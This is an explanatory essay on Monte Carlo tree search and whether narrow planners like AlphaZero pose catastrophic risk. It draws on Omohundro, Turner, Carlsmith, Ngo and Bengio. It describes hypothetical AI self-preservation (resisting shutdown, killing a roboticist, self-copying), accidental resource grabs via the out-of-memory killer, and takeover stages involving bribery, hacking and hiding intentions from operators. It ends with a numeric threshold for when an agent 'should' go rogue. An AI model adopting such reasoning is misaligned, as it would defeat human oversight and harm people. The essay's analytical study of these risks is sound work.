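# Does Monte Carlo tree search pose a catastrophic risk? Narrow search and general capability in arguments about AI danger

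## How Monte Carlo tree search works and what makes a system narrow

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a planning method for computer programs. Before choosing a move, a program that uses it simulates many possible futures, keeps statistics on how each move has fared, and runs more of its remaining simulations on the promising ones. Most of its uses are in board games. DeepMind's program AlphaGo used MCTS when it defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. AlphaZero, which also used it, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at the end of 2017.

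These programs plan better than any human in their games, and they have never endangered anyone outside them. Yet much of the writing on AI catastrophe concerns machines that are very good at planning. A dangerous planner might differ from AlphaZero in having more computing power, a better search algorithm, or something outside the search. To judge which difference matters, we need to know what the search does, and the basic version is simple enough to follow by hand.

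### The search

In principle, a program could play Go perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, puts the number of possible sequences at roughly 250 to the power of 150, based on about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game. Chess has fewer, about 35 to the power of 80, but still far too many to search. Chess programs traditionally look a limited number of moves ahead and then score the position with a handwritten formula based on pieces, king safety and so on. Nobody managed to write a good enough formula for Go.

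An alternative is to score a position by playing it out at random many times and averaging the results. If random play from some position usually ends in a win for Black, the position is probably good for Black. Coulom (2006), in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, joined this kind of scoring to a search tree and gave the method its name. The tree is a record of positions, called nodes, with the current position at its root and a branch for each move. In its common form the method repeats four steps:

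1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program moves down through positions already in the tree, taking at each one the move with the highest score under a rule given below, until it reaches a position with a move it has not yet tried.
2. Expansion. It adds the position after that move to the tree as a new node.
3. Simulation. From the new node it plays random moves for both sides until the game ends. Programmers call such a run a playout or rollout.
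4. Backing up the result. For every node on the path back to the root, it adds one to the count of visits and credits the win to the side that won.

When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the best average, because a high average over a handful of random games is often luck.

The selection step requires care. Some earlier Go programs saved time by permanently discarding moves that had done badly in the first simulations. Coulom considered this dangerous inside a search tree, because a move can look poor under random play until the search goes deeper and finds a decisive follow-up. His program, Crazy Stone, gave weak-looking moves fewer simulations but never let their share fall to zero. It won the gold medal for Go on the small 9×9 board at the 11th Computer Olympiad.

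In the same year Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*, supplied the selection rule that most later programs adapt. They treated each node as a gambler's problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and the machines that he has hardly tried. Their rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), gives each move the score

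mean value + c · √(ln N / n)

where the mean value is the move's share of wins so far, n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N is the number that have passed through the position above it, and c is a constant that sets how much weight to give to exploration. The slot-machine formula from which Kocsis and Szepesvári started has c equal to √2, or about 1.4.

Suppose a position has had 100 simulations, divided among three moves. With c = 1.4 the scores come out as follows.

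| Move | Wins / simulations | Mean value | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 / 60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| B | 15 / 30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| C | 4 / 10 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

The search tries C next, although C has the worst record, because ten random games are weak evidence. A move that really wins 60% of the time will win four or fewer out of ten about one time in six, so C may well be as good as A. If the program ignored C from now on, C's record would stay at four out of ten and any mistake about it would never be corrected, whereas one more simulation takes almost no computation. The bonus in effect allows for how much better a move might be than its record, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. If C lost its next five simulations, its score would drop just below B's and the search would turn to B. But if the search stopped at 100 simulations, the program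 would play A, which has the most visits.

Because ln N keeps growing, a neglected move's bonus slowly rises until the move is tried again. Kocsis and Szepesvári used this to prove that, for problems of bounded length, the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. The proof assumes that the simulator behaves like the real problem. The search converges on the best move according to the simulator, and if the simulator is wrong about the world, more searching will not correct the error.

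### From random playouts to learned networks

MCTS programs using random playouts, with some refinements to make them less random, reached the level of strong amateurs at Go on the full 19×19 board. AlphaGo improved on this by adding neural networks, large adjustable functions that a program fits to examples. Silver and colleagues trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from human games until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of it by having it play earlier versions of itself, and used games between the improved copies to train a "value network", which estimates who will win from a given position.

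AlphaGo used both networks in its tree search. The policy network's probabilities scaled the exploration bonus, so the search looked first at moves that a strong player might consider. The network trained only on human games worked better here than the stronger self-trained copy, presumably because human players consider a wider spread of moves. The value network scored each new node, but AlphaGo still ran one fast playout and averaged its result equally with the network's estimate. This mixture won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, the first time a program had defeated a professional on the full board without a handicap.

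AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017, used no playouts, had one network instead of two, and learned entirely from games against itself (DeepMind, 2017). Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a version without the parts specific to Go. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. In training, the program runs 800 simulations before every move. After each game, the training procedure shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured and its estimates towards the actual result. As the network improves, so does the search, which then produces better examples for training the network.

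AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion, after four hours of training on several thousand specialised chips. It lost none of the 100 games in a match between them. It examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, which gives an idea of how much work the network saves. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) announced a full evaluation, which appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2018.

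Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, set out the selection rule that AlphaZero and its successor use. Slightly simplified, it is

mean value + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where P is the probability that the network gives to the move and c is about 1.25. In the example above, suppose the network gives A 60%, B 38% and C only 2%. The scores become roughly 0.72, 0.65 and 0.42, and the search goes back to A. A trained network can thus starve an unpromising move almost completely, which is why a few hundred simulations are enough. The price is that the search inherits the network's blind spots and takes much longer to discover that it was wrong about C.

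AlphaZero was given the rules of each game and used them to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. Its successor, MuZero, does none of this with given rules inside its search tree, a change that matters for the question of danger. It uses three learned functions instead. The first turns what the program observes (a Go board, or recent frames from an Atari video game) into an internal state, which is an array of numbers. The second takes an internal state and a possible action and returns the next internal state and any immediate reward. The third returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained all three together to predict rewards, values and good moves a few steps ahead. The training doesn't require the internal state to resemble the board, as long as the predictions are accurate.

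MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and outscored the previous best program in 42 of a standard set of 57 Atari games. According to the MuZero paper, earlier planning programs all needed known rules or an accurate simulator, which had kept them out of robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants. A learned model removes that barrier, at least in principle, though the model may still be inaccurate.

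### The four parts of a planner

Any planner of this kind has four parts. The search procedure selects which futures to examine. The world model predicts what follows from an action. The action space is the set of outputs the system can choose from. The objective is the quantity the system uses to rank outcomes. The four cases below all use some version of MCTS as the search procedure but differ in the other three parts.

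| Planner | World model | Action space | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT, sailing test | Simulator of a boat and changing wind on a grid | 7 directions | Reach the destination at the lowest cost |
| AlphaZero, chess | Rules of chess | 4,672 encoded moves | Win 1, draw 0, loss −1 |
| AlphaZero, Go | Rules of Go | 361 points on the board, or pass | Win 1, loss −1 |
| MuZero, Ms. Pac-Man | Learned predictions of rewards, values and good moves | 8 joystick actions | Points scored, with later points counting slightly less |

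The sailing test comes from the original UCT paper. Kocsis and Szepesvári ran their algorithm on artificial game trees and then on the problem of finding a sailboat's quickest route under shifting winds, where it needed far fewer samples than two rival planners to reach the same accuracy. Their pseudocode shows that one algorithm could handle both because it needs only a few things from its subject: the available actions, the state and reward that follow from an action, whether a state is final, and a rough value where the search stops early. It can run on anything that supplies these. Baier writes in *Research Summary* that the method needs "only a generative model of the domain", meaning something that can produce sample outcomes. The formula for the score of move C contains nothing specific to chess, sailing or any other subject.

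The same holds for search more widely. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, places AlphaGo's search in the same family as the algorithms behind satellite navigation, transport scheduling, robot assembly planning and protein design. People don't generally consider route-finding software dangerous, even though its algorithms are closely related to the search AlphaGo used to beat the world champion at Go.

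MCTS can be applied to many problems, but it doesn't work equally well on all of them. After AlphaGo's success, the IBM researcher Francesca Rossi told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that the techniques seemed general enough for settings other than games. John Langford of Microsoft Research was more sceptical. In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, he noted that MCTS had long been unusually effective in Go, and doubted that AlphaGo's approach would carry over to board games where MCTS did poorly. Chess was one such game, as programs using traditional MCTS had been much weaker than conventional engines. AlphaZero later supported Rossi's view by succeeding at chess, but this required a network trained on tens of millions of chess games. Langford's broader remark that mastering Go is "quite far from everything" has held up better, because chess and shogi are both fairly similar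 to Go.

That network is the only component that is hard to place in the fourfold division. It guides the search, so it could count as part of the procedure, but everything in it concerns a single game. It is simplest to treat it as a summary of earlier searches. Its probabilities approximate those a longer search would produce, and its values approximate the objective's final value. On this view, its content comes from the model, action space and objective it was trained with, so it is as narrow as they are.

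A system's narrowness comes from its model, outputs and objective rather than its search. With a thousand times more computing power, AlphaZero would search a larger tree and play better chess, but every node would still be a chess position because the rules of chess generate all of them. Its model cannot represent someone unplugging the computer or buying a second one, so the program cannot evaluate how such events would affect its chances. Its outputs would still be chess moves, and its objective would still depend only on the result on the board.

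Tests of longer searches point the same way. When Coulom gave Crazy Stone four, eight and sixteen minutes per game against the conventional program GNU Go, it won 25%, 32% and 36% of the time, though with margins of error of nearly five points either way. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in its training. In Atari games, it stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move and got slightly worse beyond that. They attribute the difference to a less accurate model in Atari. So more computing power improves performance within the domain as long as the model is good enough, but it did not widen the domain in any of these tests.

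An action space is narrow in a different way from a model, because what its outputs are connected to matters more than how many there are. A list of 4,672 outputs is harmless when each one moves a piece on a board, but the same number of outputs could open valves in a chemical plant without the program being any cleverer. Engineers make these connections, so judging whether a planner is narrow requires looking at the whole installation as well as the code.

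### Narrow, general, goal-directed, catastrophic

Here, a narrow system is one whose world model, action space and objective cover a single bounded domain, however strong it is there. General capability means competence across many unrelated domains, including ones nobody specifically built the system for. Russell sets a more demanding standard for what he calls general-purpose AI, which must quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where humans can. He also warns against placing narrow and general systems on a single scale of intelligence, citing a chess program, which plans very well but cannot remember at all.

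The word "general" causes some confusion because game researchers use it in a different sense. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be "general *and* strong", and the title of the AlphaZero paper also uses the word. It describes the method, which Silver and colleagues used to train three narrow systems, one for each game. The system that plays chess has no outputs for placing a stone on a Go board.

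A system is goal-directed if it reliably steers towards an outcome by changing its actions when circumstances change. AlphaZero is a clear example, because whatever the opponent plays, it searches again from the new position and finds another route to a win. A web search engine is nearly the opposite, since it covers almost every subject but, in Russell's words, "cannot plan at all". Breadth and goal-directedness can therefore occur separately, and AlphaZero's safety record cannot be due to a lack of goal-directedness.

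Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control over events, or human extinction. This threshold is deliberately high: an industrial controller that wrecks a factory or a trading program that bankrupts its owner does serious damage but falls far below it.

The search procedure in MCTS does not depend on its subject, so nothing in MCTS itself prevents someone from giving it a broader model, more consequential actions or an objective that concerns the world outside a game. MuZero took a step towards a broader model by learning its model from experience. AIXI, a theoretical agent whose model includes every computable environment, goes further, as do working programs that combine tree search with language models. Russell says the risk changes when systems leave "artificially defined environments such as the simulated Go board" for the real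 world. People can state a game's objective completely and correctly because the rules define winning, but he argues that there is very little chance they can do the same for objectives in the real world.

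## The claim that even a chess machine would seek resources

Steve Omohundro, a researcher with a background in mathematics and machine learning, argues that a powerful planner can be unsafe even when it is playing a board game whose objective people can state completely. For years, his standard example of a machine with a harmless goal and harmful behaviour has been a robot that plays chess.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless designers explicitly counteract these "drives". He presented the paper at a conference in March 2008, where an earlier speaker on military robots had suggested that some listeners might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of the presentation, responded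 that unless its designers were very careful, a chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" and would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

### From goal to subgoal

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, works through the example most fully. The robot has a utility function, a formula for scoring outcomes, that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The argument then goes as follows:

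1. The robot compares the futures that might follow from each of its actions and takes the action with the highest expected number of wins.
2. In any future where someone unplugs it, it wins no more games.
3. Actions that keep it plugged in therefore score higher, and staying plugged in becomes a subgoal, although nobody programmed it.
4. If the robot predicts that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, actions that stop the roboticist permanently score higher still. The utility function gives no negative weight to murder.

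As a hypothetical example, if the robot wins ten games a day and has a year of play ahead of it, it would forgo 3,650 wins by letting someone unplug it, but less than one by spending an hour disabling the switch.

The other drives follow the same pattern. The last column of the table below lists what a machine would have to represent to derive each subgoal.

| Subgoal | How it serves chess | What the machine must represent |
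|---|---|---|
| Stay switched on | A machine that is off wins nothing | Itself, the switch, the people who might use it |
| Get computing power and money | Better search; chess books and tutors | Its own hardware, other computers, banks |
| Make copies | Some survive if others do not, and more machines play more chess | Its own code and places to run it |
| Keep its goal | A robot that also values checkers plays less chess | Its own utility function and who could edit it |
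| Improve its algorithms | A single cost, then a gain in every later game | Its own program |

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced this to a conditional. If a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it cannot play while it is off, then it has a reason to stay on. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the logic, while some adults in his audiences had stood up and shouted at him. He chose chess because it is simple and seems harmless, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to almost any simple goal except those he calls "perverse", such as turning yourself off.

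Instrumental convergence is the general thesis that very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists the usual candidates: staying alive, preserving one's final goals, resources, information, cognitive self-enhancement and keeping one's options open. Many of these, perhaps all, count as seeking power.

### What the argument needs

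Omohundro's sentence is hard to fault as advice to a chess player who understands the situation. But a machine can follow the advice only if it can work out that it won't play chess while switched off. Omohundro included this condition in his talk, where he assumed a system with "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". His argument depends mostly on this assumption and on his definition of an intelligent system as one that pursues its goal by taking actions in the world.

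AlphaZero doesn't meet these conditions, because its model and outputs cover only the board. It also scores only the current game, whereas Omohundro's robot counts wins over its whole future, so losing electricity tomorrow would reduce the robot's total. Even if somebody added the off switch to AlphaZero's model, a shutdown scheduled for after the game would not affect its choice of move.

*AI prediction case study 5* divides Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in his paper for the weak claim. That seems about right for chess. It is easy to describe a chess robot that would fight for its power supply, which shows that a harmless-sounding goal is no protection by itself, but none of the chess programs people have built work like that robot.

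Responsible Intelligent Systems, a Dutch research project, made this point more aggressively in a 2018 blog post, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*. It argued that a chess program's goal has meaning only relative to the search space its designers gave it, so stepping outside the game to reach the goal is "impossible by definition". It conceded that a program whose search space included actions beyond chess would find the tactics Omohundro describes. For example, nobody should be surprised if a military drone taught to play chess kills its opponent. Omohundro could accept all of this, since he stipulates that his robot acts in the world. The two sides agree about what would happen in each case but disagree about which case to call a "chess machine". However, "impossible by definition" goes too far, because a program with a limited search space still runs on a physical computer, and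 its search can affect that computer in ways the search space leaves out.

### The engines that left other programs alone

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, criticised a related attempt to derive dangerous goals from intelligence alone. Some writers had argued that a very intelligent system must look as if it maximises expected utility, and that such maximisers are dangerous. Shah replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a function that awards a point for each twitch. Calling a system a utility maximiser therefore does not show whether it has goals in the ordinary sense. Shah noted that Omohundro's paper assumes that an artificial intelligence has goals, because it defines one as something that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them.

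In the discussion of Shah's post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter said that a chess program seems as goal-directed as anything could be. Chess and Go programs had become superhuman and had found plans that no human would have found, yet none had tried to shut down other programs on the same computer to free up processing power. The commenter thought that if the theory implies they should have, it isn't very useful.

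AlphaZero is a counterexample to the sweeping version of the theory, on which strong play and a goal are enough to produce the drives. It doesn't refute the version that states its conditions, which correctly predicts that AlphaZero won't develop them. But that prediction comes almost entirely from the conditions. To forecast how a system will behave, we need to know what it models and what it can do, and we can't learn either from the fact that it is "goal-directed".

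Another participant suggested that the engines might not have run for long enough. This is unconvincing for search over known rules. Someone asked by what mechanism Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would start seeking resources if it ran for longer. It is hard to think of one, because such a program uses extra time to examine more chess positions.

### How a tree search might kill other programs by accident

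A further reply in the same discussion is much better, because it accepts that the engine has no idea other programs exist. It relies on training instead of planning. Roughly, the scenario runs like this:

1. A search tree takes up memory, since the program stores statistics for every position it adds. Programmers normally limit this. Suppose that the limit is missing or badly chosen, for instance because it restricts the depth of the tree and not the total number of positions.
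2. During training, the tree sometimes grows so wide that the computer runs out of memory.
3. The operating system steps in. Linux has a component, the out-of-memory killer, that ends a running program to keep the machine working. It does not always choose the program that caused the shortage, so the tree search may survive while others die.
4. The memory those programs were using becomes available to the search, which can now store a larger tree and judge positions more accurately.
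5. More accurate judgement wins more games. Training strengthens whatever tended to come before the wins, and the network gradually comes to favour lines of play that make the tree spread out early, with deeper searching later.

The resulting engine would regularly kill other programs and play better because of it. This requires no output labelled "kill program" and no representation of an operating system.

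*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by repeatedly copying and varying the most successful ones. One provides a precedent from a graduate AI class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. The final project was a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most students submitted conventional search programs, but one entry was an evolved neural network that encoded moves in a way that allowed an enormous range of coordinates, so it could place a mark extremely far from the rest of the game. Networks that did so right away won many matches because the opposing programs expanded their internal representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

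Like AlphaZero, the evolved network had no representation of computer memory. Selection was based on the results of real matches, and a crash counted as a win, so a move that caused crashes spread. A system's world model therefore limits what it can plan but doesn't fully limit what it can exploit, because training and evolution run on real computers and can reward any side effect that improves the score, even if nothing in the system represents it.

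The AlphaZero case is less plausible than the tic-tac-toe one, though. The tic-tac-toe network sent its moves to other people's programs, and it had outputs large enough to break them. AlphaZero chooses from a fixed list of moves that any chess program can handle, so it could act only indirectly, through its own memory use. The commenter admitted that AlphaZero's network might never detect the benefit, which could look like random noise in its estimates, and thought a variant whose network directly controls the growth of the tree was a better candidate. AlphaZero's training, as DeepMind described it, fits the scenario even less well. It used a fixed 800 simulations per move, each of which adds at most one position to the tree, so spare memory would not have helped. In self-play, any freed memory would also normally help both sides, which weakens the link between causing a shortage and winning.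 The scenario requires a program that, during training, keeps searching until it runs out of time or memory.

The commenter who raised the original objection answered that a memory cap would prevent this. They argued that a programmer who thought about memory would add a cap without having heard of instrumental convergence, while one who knew only the theory might never think to. This is a good point about the theory's usefulness, but it is less reassuring about accidents in general, because the students in Austin could also have capped the size of their boards and evidently did not think of it.

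An accident of this sort could destroy unsaved work or take down a shared server, and if the same computer happened to be running hospital equipment, somebody could die. Omohundro said that a self-improving system would treat barriers its designers might put around it as "problems to solve", but an engine that had learned by accident to kill other programs could not respond this way. Once an administrator set a limit, killing programs would no longer help the engine, and it would have no means of looking for another source of memory. Further training might turn up a new exploit, but only if some variation in play happened to trigger it and improve the results. It is very hard to see how a series of such accidents, each one rewarded in chess games, could end with an engine copying itself to another machine or defending its power supply. The harm would stay on the computers where the engine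 runs, far below the threshold for catastrophe.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Omohundro argued from examples and from economics. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examined whether a version of the claim could be proved. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical description of an agent's situation. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, and probabilities for which state follows each action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

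They defined the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different reward functions. In symbols,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The fraction at the front converts a total into an amount per step. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state for ever has power 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to settle in has power 2/3, since the better of two random numbers is 2/3 on average.

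A small example shows why most goals favour keeping options open. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single state, A, where it must stay for ever. The right path leads to a junction from which it can settle in either B or C. Give the three final states rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and assume the agent cares only about its long-run average. There are six possible orders:

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Best path |
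|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Going right is best in four cases out of six. If the right path led to a thousand final states instead of two, going right would be best in 1,000 cases out of 1,001.

The theorem defines "most reward functions" by this reshuffling. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, then for any reward function, at least as many of the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller. An agent that has been shut down can't reach any other state, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A player about to meet a ghost on the left can reach one "game over" screen by going left and thousands of other long-run outcomes by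 going elsewhere. Most ways of rewarding the states of the game, including ones unrelated to its normal score, make it better to stay alive.

The proof covers optimal policies in finite processes where the agent sees the full state, and the result about shutdown assumes that the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the optimality requirement and found similar tendencies in many decision-making procedures that can be given different goals, including some that learn. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that designers don't choose reward functions at random. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions how much we can learn about existential risk from such results.

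Applying the theorem to a chess engine first requires specifying the decision process. In the game's own process, the states are board positions, the actions are legal moves, and the opponent's replies are part of the environment, so the options that most reward functions favour keeping open are further board positions. Chess players call having many moves available mobility. Two computer-chess researchers, Beal and Smith, found this effect when they gave an engine random numbers instead of sensible evaluations. Deeper searches still beat shallower ones. A branch with more moves has more chances of containing a high number, so the engine drifted towards positions where it had many moves, and mobility tends to be an advantage in real chess.

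Even within chess, this is only a tendency across reward functions. The actual objective in chess is checkmate, which ends the game and leaves no further options, so AlphaZero gives up mobility when doing so leads to mate.

No state in this process corresponds to the computer being off. Reshuffling the rewards cannot attach one to a power cut or a second processor, so the theorem yields no prediction about electricity. Turner and colleagues conclude that the kind of agents they study would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". That conclusion requires a decision process that includes deactivation as a state and an available action that prevents it. An engineer could write such a process for a chess robot by including the power cable and the roboticist as well as the board. For most reward functions in that larger process, an optimal policy would keep the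 machine running.

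## The claim that catastrophe requires general, goal-directed competence

A chess robot that understood its power cable might well guard it, but that alone would not cause a catastrophe. The roboticist could still switch off the electricity at the fuse box, or phone somebody who could. To keep playing indefinitely, the robot would have to outmanoeuvre everyone who might ever want it off, whatever method they used. The central position in the debate about AI catastrophe builds on this observation. Its holders see a takeover as a long task that spans many domains, including people, computers, money and physical supplies, and they think only a system able to model and act in all of them could carry it out.

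The claim covers disasters that an AI system causes by itself, against the wishes of the people running it. It does not address what people might deliberately do with a narrow system.

### What a takeover would involve

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) suggests that a rogue superintelligent system would probably start by planning and gathering resources and skills. It would then gain influence by manipulating public opinion, bribing people and hacking, and finally disempower humanity, perhaps with engineered bioweapons. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues don't think anyone can predict the details, just as nobody can predict the exact moves a chess program will use to beat them.

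Each stage requires several kinds of competence. Until robots are as dexterous and common as people, the system needs human workers to keep its power stations and chip factories running, so it has to persuade, pay or deceive them. It might get the money to pay them by stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. To survive discovery, it needs copies of itself on many computers. It also has to hide its intentions throughout, because its operators would shut it down if they found out.

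One missing skill can be enough to make a plan fail, because people respond to what they discover. A program that could hack better than anyone but had no other skills might copy itself onto ten thousand computers, and a week later security companies might publish a way to remove it. To stay ahead of them, it might have to bribe an employee or secretly rent a data centre, both of which require skills other than hacking.

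This explains why the position requires breadth. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains why it also requires goals. A plane crash or nuclear meltdown may do terrible damage, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up. Carlsmith argues that a system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows. It also won't resist correction, so he finds it hard to see why people would fail to contain the problem in time. That seems right for most malfunctions. The exceptions are things that spread without a plan, such as pathogens and computer viruses, which Carlsmith mentions as closer analogies. A bad enough pathogen could kill a large share of humanity without having goals, so the argument is more convincing about permanent loss of control than about mass death.

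### The conditions

Carlsmith limits his argument to systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability. The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- Agentic planning. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness. Its model is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

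He offers a rough test for the third. The system should be able to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it must use those predictions when it plans.

Game programs easily meet the second condition. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero as agentic planners, but not thermostats or forest fires. AlphaGo fails the third condition because it models only the Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request can fail the second, because it can write a plan without using one to choose its own actions.

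Carlsmith deliberately left generality off the list. He thinks a specialist that met his conditions could be very dangerous. A skilled hacker could copy itself widely, for example, and a skilled scientist could design a virus. Unlike the hacking program above, his specialists understand their situation. A hacker with strategic awareness would realise that it needed to bribe someone or hire a biologist, and might use stolen money to do so. So his version of the claim requires a system to have broad knowledge but allows its strongest skills to be narrow. He still considers specialists safer on the whole. A system that excels at one kind of research but not at hacking, persuasion or strategy seems to him much less dangerous, and about as useful for curing cancer.

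The three properties define the systems Carlsmith's argument is about, but they don't establish that such systems would cause a disaster. His case for that needs further premises about incentives to build them, the difficulty of giving them safe objectives, and people's failure to stop them. In 2021 he estimated a 65% chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, and about a 5% chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then. A year later, he raised the second estimate to more than 10%.

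In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo (2020) divides goal-directedness into six abilities because he finds the usual definitions of agency too crude. Self-awareness is an agent's understanding that it is part of the world and affects it. Planning is considering many possible courses of action, including long ones, and consequentialism is choosing between them by their outcomes. Scale is sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future. Coherence is being unified behind the plan the agent has judged best, and flexibility is adapting that plan as circumstances change. All six come in degrees. Ngo's wider argument also has a premise about breadth, which is that people will build systems that are more intelligent than humans and have large-scale goals that probably conflict with ours.

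Of the six, scale is the biggest difference between a chess program and a dangerous agent. Money, allies and spare computers are useful only for goals large enough to need them, and the chess program's goal, which ends with the current game, is too small for that.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs three "pillars" to pose the dangers they describe: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, their word for the range of actions a system can take. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. Bengio and colleagues conclude that removing any one pillar would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

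These lists overlap a good deal. In the table below, agentic planning includes what Ngo calls planning and consequentialism, and strategic awareness includes what he calls self-awareness. The general agent is a leading language model of late 2026 with tools for running code and using the internet.

| Condition | AlphaZero | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | No: superhuman, but at games that confer little power | Partly: very strong in programming and some research, uneven elsewhere |
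| Agentic planning | Yes, to the end of the game | Yes, on tasks that users set |
| Strategic awareness | No | Largely: it can discuss its own shutdown in detail, but may not use this in planning |
| Scale | One game | Usually one task, sometimes worth a day or more of skilled human work |
| Coherence | High | Variable |
| Flexibility | High, on the board | High, across many subjects |
| Affordances | Legal moves | Text, code and internet access |

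AlphaZero does as well as the general agent on planning and better on coherence. It falls short on capability, awareness, scale and affordances, the rows that concern breadth. AlphaZero therefore lacks only one of the position's two requirements, generality.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect, and in what kind of environment), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo gets 3, 1, 2 and 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, gets 3, 3, 4 and 3 when it can use tools. The two have equal autonomy, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher on the other three. These ratings are only a partial check on the claim that catastrophe requires general, goal-directed competence, because they were made for a different purpose.

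More surprisingly, they give Waymo's self-driving car 4 for autonomy and 4 for efficacy, ahead of the language model on both, because it acts in the physical world with little supervision. It gets only 2 for generality. A self-driving car can kill people, but hardly anyone expects one to take over a country. Carlsmith would say that it lacks strategic awareness, because it plans with something like a road map and short-term predictions of traffic. The comparison suggests that a broad model of the world matters more to the central position than independence or physical power.

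### Why competence is not enough

A system could meet every condition in the table and still have no good reason to seize power. Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, separates the prerequisites into three groups. The system needs the right kind of agency, which is roughly what the table covers. It also needs motivations that concern outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from stolen computing power in principle but have no time to steal it. Finally, going rogue has to be better, by the system's own standards, than its best alternative.

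To illustrate the last condition with made-up numbers, suppose an agent values doing its job honestly at 80, a successful takeover at 100 and getting caught at 0. It should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 80%. If it valued honest work at only 20, the threshold would fall to 20%. Any reluctance to lie or hurt people in the process would raise the threshold.

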